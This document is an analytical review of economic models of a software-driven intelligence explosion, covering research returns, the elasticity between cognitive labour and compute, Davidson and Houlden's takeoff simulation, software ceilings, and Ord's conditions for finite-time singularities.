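(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency)

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. The paper calculates r, the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For research input, it averages the growth in staff, experiment compute and compute for running AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. This weighting assumes that a company trying to get the most research for its money will spend more on whichever input contributes more. The actual shares are unknown. Staff and experiment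 compute have both roughly tripled each year, and a 2024 estimate has efficiency tripling too, so the paper sets r at ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. That is about 15% more effort per point, the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

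To estimate how much each point raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points behind. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is one doubling for every 8 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

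The 9% could be too high. The engineers were rating themselves, and according to the paper, their fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Labour is also only one input to research, so a given gain in engineers' productivity raises research effort by less. But the 9% could also be too low for the latest models, because it is an average over more than a year and they may well add more per point than earlier ones did.

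The conclusion also depends heavily on r. Suppose efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in the highest estimate they cite, and research input still triples. Then r is 2.1 and research effort needs to double only every 9.4 points, so the reported gain of one doubling every 8 points is enough. The conclusion changes at about sevenfold growth a year. But research input may be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r again. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

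None of this contradicts an estimate of r above 1. The threshold of 1 assumes full automation, so that doubling efficiency doubles research labour. Cunningham and colleagues look at 2025 and 2026, when people still did much of the work. On their figures, doubling efficiency in those years raised research effort by a little over half a doubling.

Tadepalli objects that this approach, while avoiding assumptions about how research tasks fit together, can make less use of historical data. He adds such assumptions to reach his own estimate of 1.07, and finds that the growth rate of efficiency contributes more uncertainty than any other input. Cunningham and colleagues also want better data on efficiency, and ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024. They would also like the companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments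 and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. To study the link between capability and research effort, they propose a randomised trial measuring how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model.

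## Setting how far cognitive labour can replace compute

Most estimates of r count only people or papers as research input, although researchers also need compute for experiments. Epoch AI's summary of Erdil and colleagues' estimates, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, acknowledges that leaving out compute overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need.

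A model that accounts for experiments needs another parameter, the substitution elasticity σ (sigma), which measures how easily cognitive labour and compute can replace each other in research.

### The constant-elasticity formula

Modellers usually borrow a formula that economists use to combine workers and machines:

R = [α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour, and R is the research input that goes into the standard equation. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, with σ = 1/(1−ρ). The weight on compute is α. If K and L both start at 1, R does too, and 1% more compute from that point raises R by α%.

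When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

R = α^(1/ρ)

No number of AI researchers can raise research input above that value. The table shows R for α = 0.5.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
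| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The limit is extremely sensitive to σ just below 1. Increasing σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the limit 32-fold, and rounding 0.91 down to 0.9 cuts it to about 500. But with only ten times the labour, the rows from 0.71 to 1 are hard to tell apart.

The limit also depends on the weight α. At σ = 0.83, it is 243 if α is one third and 7.6 if α is two thirds, so two modellers who agree on σ can still get limits that differ by a factor of about 30.

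### What a bottleneck does to a simulation

Growth can accelerate for a while even if R has an upper limit. With α = 0.5, 1% more labour initially adds 0.5% to R. When σ is below 1, that percentage falls as labour increases and compute becomes the scarce input. Growth accelerates only while the percentage multiplied by r is above 1.

Take a simulation with r = 3, λ = 1 and α = 0.5, in which AI systems do all the research and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

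| σ | Growth accelerates until efficiency has risen | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 5.7-fold | 73 months |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 52 months |
| 0.91 | about 1,000-fold | 44 months |
| 1 | without end | 38 months |
| Compute left out of the model | without end | 16 months |

Adding compute to the model more than doubles the time needed for a thousandfold gain, from 16 to 38 months. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.71 nearly doubles it again, but has a much larger effect on the limit on research input, which goes from no limit to about six. A rough value of σ is therefore good enough for estimating how fast the first few years go, but not how far an explosion runs.

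In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyse long-run growth with compute held fixed. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for compute, and the condition for an explosion is the familiar r > 1. If σ is below 1, research input stops growing, so growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

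Long-run behaviour can take some time to appear. With σ = 2, r = 1.2 and α = 0.5, growth slows until labour has increased 25-fold and then speeds up.

### When the elasticity is exactly 1

At σ = 1 the formula turns into R = K^α · L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. More labour always helps, but by a constant fraction of what more labour and more compute together would achieve. With K fixed, the explosion condition becomes

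(1 − α) · r > 1

The modeller multiplies r by labour's share. With an r of 1.2 and a labour share of one half, the product is 0.6, which is too low for an explosion. The same adjustment reduced Greenblatt's 1.5 to 0.9.

Estimates of labour's share differ by about a factor of two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because wages make up around 70% of US spending on research and development. Ho and Whitfill look at AI companies instead and guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, which leaves about a third for labour. Using spending shares as weights assumes competitive markets. Their central r of 1.89 for language models becomes 1.3 when multiplied by a labour share of 0.7, and 0.63 with a share of one third. With the lower share, the top of their range falls from 3.21 to 1.07. The lower share seems the better guide here, because most US research uses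 far less compute than AI research does.

A published r may already include this adjustment, in which case multiplying it by labour's share would count the adjustment twice. Davidson, for example, made this adjustment by cutting r from 4 to 3, which is equivalent to a labour share of 75% and a much smaller reduction than Ho and Whitfill's.

### The case for a bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that σ is probably below 1, and uses an estimate from manufacturing as an illustration. Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014) used plant-level data to estimate that the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in US manufacturing is about 0.7, counting both changes within plants and shifts of production between them. According to Epoch AI, an elasticity of 0.7 in AI research would end an explosion before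 software efficiency had improved tenfold. Similarly, in the simulation above, acceleration at σ = 0.71 ends after a gain of less than sixfold, even with a generous r.

Oberfield and Raval's published version (2021) gives a lower range of 0.5 to 0.7. With α = 0.5, that would cap research input at two to five times its starting level.

Among the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around 3- to 4-fold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it can't show how hard they are to replace. Researchers have also automated much of their programming, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without progress speeding up dramatically. That observation dates from before April 2025, and coding tools have improved a lot since. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low-quality and says nobody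 has a good estimate of how far cognitive labour can replace compute in AI research. Its default assumption is still that an explosion from software alone is unlikely.

Economists make a related argument about tasks that AI systems can't do. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion, Jones and Jones found in 2017 that automating research could in principle lead to a growth singularity, but that whatever is hard to improve keeps growth bounded. Charles Jones and others have since developed the idea under the name "weak links".

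The same formula applies here, with α now standing for the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share is 10%, σ between tasks is 0.5, and people keep doing those tasks at today's pace, unlimited AI labour on the other 90% raises research output at most tenfold. If all the human researchers move to the tasks only people can do, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Tadepalli also assumes a σ between 0 and 1 for combining tasks.

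The elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is different from σ between labour and compute. Once AI systems can do every task, unautomated tasks no longer limit progress, however low σ between tasks is, but a shortage of chips for experiments would remain. The work of Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore supports a compute bottleneck only if running experiments counts as a task that no amount of cognitive labour can replace, which is the point in dispute.

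### Davidson's replies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson answers the manufacturing argument with many reasons, some stronger than others.

One objection is that the formula is being applied far outside the range of its data. Economists often estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Data from such a narrow range make it hard to tell a σ of 0.71 from a σ of 1. With compute fixed and α = 0.5, doubling labour multiplies R by 1.38 at σ = 0.71 and by 1.41 at σ = 1. Someone measuring output directly would need to be accurate to within about 2% to tell whether R can grow at most sixfold or without limit. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but it doesn't favour a σ near 1 over a low one.

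Davidson also notes that studies covering longer periods tend to find higher elasticities. This could be because, as Jones hypothesised in 2003, firms that are given time invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Factories take years or decades to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, in which case the long-run elasticity would be the relevant one.

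Factory data also can't show what happens when workers get smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times faster, with no extra compute. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but factory data does omit the effect of more capable workers.

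Davidson then works backwards from the maximum speed-up that abundant cognitive labour could produce. With such labour, a company could run smaller experiments, choose and design them better, stop the failing ones early and optimise all its software. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times fairly implausible. That rules out nearly all the economic estimates, and he settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. This σ is an intuition about the maximum speed-up, converted into a parameter. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably find a tenfold limit quite believable, and the same conversion would then give σ = 0.77.

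Arguably his most important reply is that K should measure experiments rather than compute, since researchers need compute only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so K grows in step with A, as L does. Doubling both K and L doubles R whatever σ is, so the explosion condition no longer depends on σ and is again r > 1.

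A sceptic could object that researchers can learn what works at the scale of the largest training runs only from experiments of nearly that size. When software improves, the company trains a more capable model on its chips, and the experiments that matter grow too. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Davidson also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, yet algorithms haven't improved any more slowly. This second response is weaker because a leading company could have kept running as many large experiments by buying a growing share of the world's chips.

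Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks probably won't block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He puts the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means raising effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He adds that the choice of σ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown around 100,000-fold. That threshold seems a bit high, because in the first table a thousandfold increase in labour already gives an R of 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other.

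### Estimating the elasticity from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute falls by 1%, compute per employee rises by σ%. The company then spends a larger share of its budget on compute if σ is above 1, and a smaller share if σ is below 1.

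The data took a fair amount of guesswork.

- Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
- Wages came from financial statements where these existed, which was for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- For the price of compute they used the hourly rental rates of the GPUs that each company was probably using, converted into FLOP per dollar.
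- Training compute was the yearly total for each company's models in Epoch AI's database.
- Research compute was simply a third of training compute. The news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied it to every company in every year.

They then estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, in two ways. With K as raw compute, they got σ = 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. With K as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run (research compute divided by training compute), they got σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

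The same spending data can suggest either that compute and labour are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on how the price of compute is measured. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. Raw compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure they were spending more on the input that was getting cheaper, as firms do when inputs are substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, they were spending more on the input whose price had risen, as firms do when they can't easily replace it with the other.

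Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changes the estimate of σ enormously, which shouldn't happen if that version is correctly specified.

Research compute is always a third of training compute in this data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate from the near-frontier version badly wrong. That version explains 98% of the variation in the data, but much of the fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

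Whitfill and Wu list further limits. Their data cover only four companies, and growth in training compute accounts for much of the variation. Some outside change could have raised both wages and compute use, although correcting for this with local wage levels gives similar results. They also treat all researchers as equally good and assume that the constant-elasticity formula holds.

They report that their robustness checks leave the overall picture unchanged, and most do. Using only DeepMind's data, for example, gives 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 and, with α = 0.5, implies a limit of roughly 300 times. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could still be 1 or a little more. The finding that raw compute and labour are strong substitutes therefore depends on the method used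 to price GPUs.

### Finding out

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls these results inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, and says the open question is whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. A modeller who sets σ to 0.7 or 1.5 is therefore making an assumption, probably without noticing, about how well small experiments predict large ones.

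Researchers could test directly how far cognitive labour can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill propose scaling experiments to measure how often an algorithm that helps in small training runs also helps in large ones. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many innovations they produce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies randomise both staff and compute across teams, or use AI labour in place of people to keep the cost down. Its cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

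The managers' answers would be useful for estimating labour's share but of little use for estimating σ, because doubling is too small a change. It gives a 38% improvement at σ = 0.71 and a 41% improvement at σ = 1, and no manager can distinguish the two. With a hundred times the labour on fixed compute, research input rises to 3.9 times its starting level at σ = 0.71 and to 10 times at σ = 1, a gap that even a crude experiment might detect. A company could not hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on a small research problem while holding their experiment budget fixed.

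## Setting the starting speed and the ceiling

Besides r, λ and σ, the modeller has to set how fast software improves once AI systems take over the research, and how much it can improve before it reaches a limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates both.

### The model

Davidson and Houlden's model starts when a company deploys AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much cognitive labour. The model assumes that compute stays fixed from that point, nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review, labour grows in proportion to software, and σ = 1.

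For each doubling of software, the program adds the length of the doubling to the clock and calculates the next one:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

This is the earlier formula for b with λ replaced by p, which is λ multiplied by labour's share of research input (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the central case). The paper's r already includes labour's share, so the threshold is still 1.

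The program then lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling, where more research no longer improves anything. A Monte Carlo simulation draws four inputs.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
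| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling has a uniform distribution. The other parameters have log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The paper gives a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. You can calculate this without a simulation, because a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 has 58% of its probability above 1.

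The central r of 1.2 depends partly on the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's deduction for fixed hardware lowered their estimate of r to 1.7. They then assumed that software was about ten factors of ten from its limit, so r would fall by 0.17 for each factor of ten gained. Allowing for three such gains by 2030 brought r down to 1.2. If the limit were 20 factors of ten away, r would be about 1.45 by the same reasoning. The simulation leaves out this link because it draws r and the ceiling independently.

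### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of how much 900 times the labour would speed up software progress.

- Five AI researchers, asked outright about overall AI progress, gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so they convert this to 10 times for software.
- The same researchers gave higher figures when asked about separate gains, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. These imply 28 times.
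- The AI 2027 forecasters had asked researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down. Their answers imply 21 times.
- The growth equation gives 15 times. Thirty times as many copies multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking has the larger effect because it doesn't cause duplicated work.

Davidson and Houlden chose a central value of 8, lower than all four estimates, because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easiest improvements. None of the four estimates is a measurement. Even the equation relies on a λ of 0.6, for which they know of no good evidence.

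The speed-up also depends on when the simulation starts. If it starts when AI multiplies labour only tenfold, the takeoff begins slowly. Starting at a 100,000-fold increase makes early progress very fast, but much of the takeoff has already happened by then. The choice of 900 is at least close to the jump in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which estimates that one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands.

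The speed-up works like δ in the standard equation. Doubling the speed-up halves every doubling time, but it can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. It can still matter more than r in the first few years.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software, counting gains in capability, has recently doubled every 3 months. The first doubling after full automation then takes six weeks with a speed-up of 2 and about three days with a speed-up of 32. Suppose p = 0.3 and there is no ceiling. A run with r = 1.2 and the low speed-up accelerates but takes 13 months to reach a thousandfold gain. A run with r = 0.8 and the high speed-up reaches it in five weeks, even though its progress slows down.

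Doubling the initial speed can also give a rough estimate of the effect of twice the compute, as Davidson suggests in the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

### What a ceiling does

In the simplest model of a ceiling, growth follows the standard equation until software reaches a fixed limit, then stops. Suppose again that the first doubling takes 6 months and λ = 1, and that the limit comes after either 10 doublings (a thousandfold gain) or 30 (a billionfold gain).

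| r | Time to a ceiling at 10 doublings | Time to a ceiling at 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 38 months | 53 months |
| 0.8 | 12 years | 476 years |

At r = 1.2, the last 20 doublings take only 16 months, so raising the ceiling makes the jump a million times larger but adds little to its duration. At r = 0.8, the thirtieth doubling alone takes 76 years, so progress becomes very slow long before it reaches the higher ceiling. A forecaster interested in the next few decades would need to know where the ceiling is if r = 1.2 but could mostly ignore it if r = 0.8.

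The contrast is weaker when extra labour speeds up research less. With p = 0.3 instead of 1, the two times become 52 and 114 months at r = 1.2, and 6 and 35 years at r = 0.8.

A gradual ceiling affects the results more, because it slows progress from the start. If r begins at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, the first ten doublings take 47 months under the 30-doubling ceiling (again with λ = 1). The tenth doubling alone takes 67 years under the 10-doubling ceiling. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

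If r declines steadily, growth accelerates only until r falls to 1. This happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, where r₀ is the starting value of r. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 factors of ten away, acceleration ends one sixth of the way there, after a gain of about 70-fold in training efficiency. If r starts at 3.6, acceleration lasts for 72% of the distance, or nearly eight factors of ten.

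In the central case, with r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the pace therefore peaks at no more than about a third above its starting level, so most of the speed comes from the initial jump.

### The results

Davidson and Houlden report how often the simulation compresses a given amount of AI progress into a short period. They measure progress by how many years it would take at the recent pace, counting gains from both compute and software. For comparison, roughly three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

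| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The distribution of initial speed-ups alone almost reproduces the one-year column. Since software accounts for half of recent progress, three years of AI progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before. If the pace stayed constant after the initial jump and there were no ceiling, this would happen in the 60% of draws with a speed-up above 6. Ten years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of 20, which 17% of draws exceed.

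The match is partly coincidence, because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down or hit the ceiling. There is no such match in the four-month column, where a constant pace would give 21% and 0% instead of 41% and 12%. So the chance of a moderately fast year depends mostly on the initial speed-up, while the most extreme outcomes also require a high r and a distant ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They trust a looser conclusion, that AI progress over one year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and could be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. The 30-times limit follows directly from an input, because no draw allows more than 16 years of progress before the ceiling, so no run could fit 30 years of progress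 into one.

They also tested two changes to the model. Allowing for the time needed to retrain each new system moved the results by only a percentage point or two. Letting the speed-up build gradually over five years raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, but that version also used a higher central r of 1.7 and a ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. Davidson says in the online discussion that with unchanged inputs the gradual version would give a slower takeoff.

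### Where the ceiling estimate comes from

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, 30 years of learning take about 10^24 FLOP. They suppose that the first AI to fully automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train and, once trained, runs as efficiently as the brain. Its training is then 10,000 times less efficient than a person's, and they use a range of 100 to a million for this gap.

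People don't learn as efficiently as possible either. Davidson and Houlden list ways to improve on human learning and guess how much each could add.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
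| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains give 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10, because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. They then add the gap of 2 to 6 factors of ten between AI and human learning, which gives a range of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this range as 6 to 16 years of progress.

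The largest entry also has the most explicit calculation behind it. A 2022 DeepMind paper, usually called the Chinchilla paper, found that a language model learns most efficiently with about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller system with more data could match a brain while using roughly 30,000 times less compute. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it is very uncertain whether the rule applies.

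Oddly, the comparison with human learning also implies that the more compute the first fully automated AI researcher needs for training, the more room it has to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes 10^29 FLOP instead of 10^28, which widens the gap to human learning to five factors of ten. It adds Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 and takes the midpoint of the total, about 12. Because this result uses their range, it isn't independent support for their estimate.

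Physics sets a firmer limit on chips than on software. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Forethought calculates that it leaves room for chips to become about 6.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient, or more if reversible computing can get around it. The limit restricts how many operations a chip can perform per joule, but not how much an AI system can learn from each operation.

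### Whether any data constrain it

Past progress reveals very little about a distant ceiling. Ord gives the example of adding a small braking term to exponential growth, which produces an S-curve:

Ȧ = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the level of software, k is its initial growth rate, and K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K). When software is a thousandth of the way to the ceiling, it therefore grows only 0.1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and nobody measures AI progress that precisely. A steady decline in r would show up earlier, but in Davidson and Houlden's central case r falls by only about 0.11 for each tenfold improvement in software, which is much less than the uncertainty in any published estimate of r.

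A reader in the online discussion of the paper asked why better learning algorithms should add 3 to 30 times and not 300 times or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this guess was "especially ungrounded" and that it would be fair to use a much wider range and give more weight to dramatic explosions. He rejected the charge that the paper contains no evidence about the size of an explosion, and gave five reasons:

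- r may already be below 1, in which case the explosion is short wherever the ceiling is.
- Ten years of progress means about ten factors of ten in efficiency, which is large by historical standards, so r could well fall below 1 along the way.
- The gap between AI and human learning is at least roughly calculable.
- Readers can see where some of the further gains come from, such as the brain's shortage of data.
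- The remaining guesses came from people with relevant expertise, who might have found no large gains beyond the brain but in fact found several.

The first two are good reasons to doubt a very large explosion, but they concern r more than the ceiling. The next two help with the lower end of the range. None of the five excludes a ceiling far above 16 orders of magnitude.

Davidson had also argued against a high ceiling by citing Epoch AI, which found no reliable case of training efficiency improving much more than a hundredfold. Another reader pointed out that Epoch AI measured how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of ability, while the ceiling is about how much ability a fixed amount of compute can produce. Reductions in compute may reach a limit sooner, since no one could train a human-level system with almost no compute. Davidson accepted that this weakened his argument.

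He then raised the upper limit from 10 to 16 factors of ten beyond human learning and reran the simulation. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of at least ten years' progress rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years' progress in four months rose from roughly zero to 10%.

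## Choosing the form of the growth equation

Nearly every calculation so far has used a power law, in which the speed of progress is proportional to A raised to some power:

Ȧ = k · A^p

The standard equation becomes a power law once AI systems do all the research on fixed compute, with p = 1 + λ − β. The condition p > 1 is then the same as r > 1. (Davidson and Houlden use the letter p for something else.)

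If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly higher, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Under a power law, then, any growth that outpaces every exponential also takes A to infinity by a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while "self-sustaining acceleration" only requires that AI systems can speed up progress without extra labour or compute from outside. Ord shows that the link between the two comes from the power law.

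### A test for reaching infinity

Ord replaces A^p with an unspecified function f(A), so that Ȧ = f(A). At any level of A, the time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the current speed. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. If the total has no limit, A never gets there, however fast it grows. (The function also has to stay positive all the way up, or progress stops.)

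For a power law, the total time to reach infinity is A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)). This is finite for every p above 1, so lowering p towards 1 delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) calculated that with k = A₀ = 1, the singularity occurs at time 1 when p = 2 and at time 100 when p = 1.01.

With Ȧ = k · A · log A, the percentage growth rate is k · log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A remains finite at every date, because the time needed to reach a given level also grows without limit, as log(log A). If A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after six months, it squares every six months, reaching 65,536 after two years and about 10^308 after five.

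Ord tabulates many such functions. A few of them show where the border lies.

| Speed of progress, Ȧ | Shape of A over time | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A · log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A · (log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t*−t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes |

The range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, since squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back. Moravec (1999) came across this range more than 25 years before Ord, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate set by their speed. Growth was exponential if speed rose in proportion to knowledge and singular if speed rose with the square of knowledge. He had expected tame behaviour between these two cases and was surprised that the change to singular growth came there.

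Ord suggests one way that research could follow A · log A. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each gains a little from the others' work, each one's output might rise with the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made much the same argument in a discussion with Moravec, using the value of a computer network as his example. But Ord concedes that duplicated work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push the equation out of the strip. He would treat this argument as an interesting footnote if it were his only one.

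### Research in cycles

Ord's more important argument concerns time. The standard equation lets every improvement feed back into research instantly. In practice a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research, so capability rises in steps. If A_n is the level after n cycles, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every cycle takes the same amount of time, no choice of f can produce a singularity, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

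Growth in discrete cycles keeps A finite, but it can still be very fast. If each cycle adds f(A) = A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10 trillion. At three months per cycle, this takes a year and a half. The gain exceeds Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of the ceiling, 11 factors of ten, so it makes no difference that A can't reach infinity.

Cycles might also get shorter. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time and proves that a singularity has two separate requirements:

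- The lengths of all the cycles must add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the cycles must add up to an infinite total.

Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, add up to two months. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they don't meet the requirement, however large the gain per cycle.

Ord compares two extreme feedback loops. In the first, cycle n takes 1/n of a month and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 of a month and adds only 1/n to A. Ord doesn't specify the unit of time, so months are used here for illustration. Only the second loop has a singularity. Starting from A = 1, however, the first loop passes 10^600 in just over two months, while the second has reached only about 66 after four years and takes more than eight years to reach infinity. A modeller who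 checked only for a singularity would therefore worry about the wrong loop.

### Solomonoff's example

Ord illustrates the requirement on cycle times with an example adapted from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In the example, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes 24 months. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after it 6, then 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The total is 48 months, at which point computing speed is infinite.

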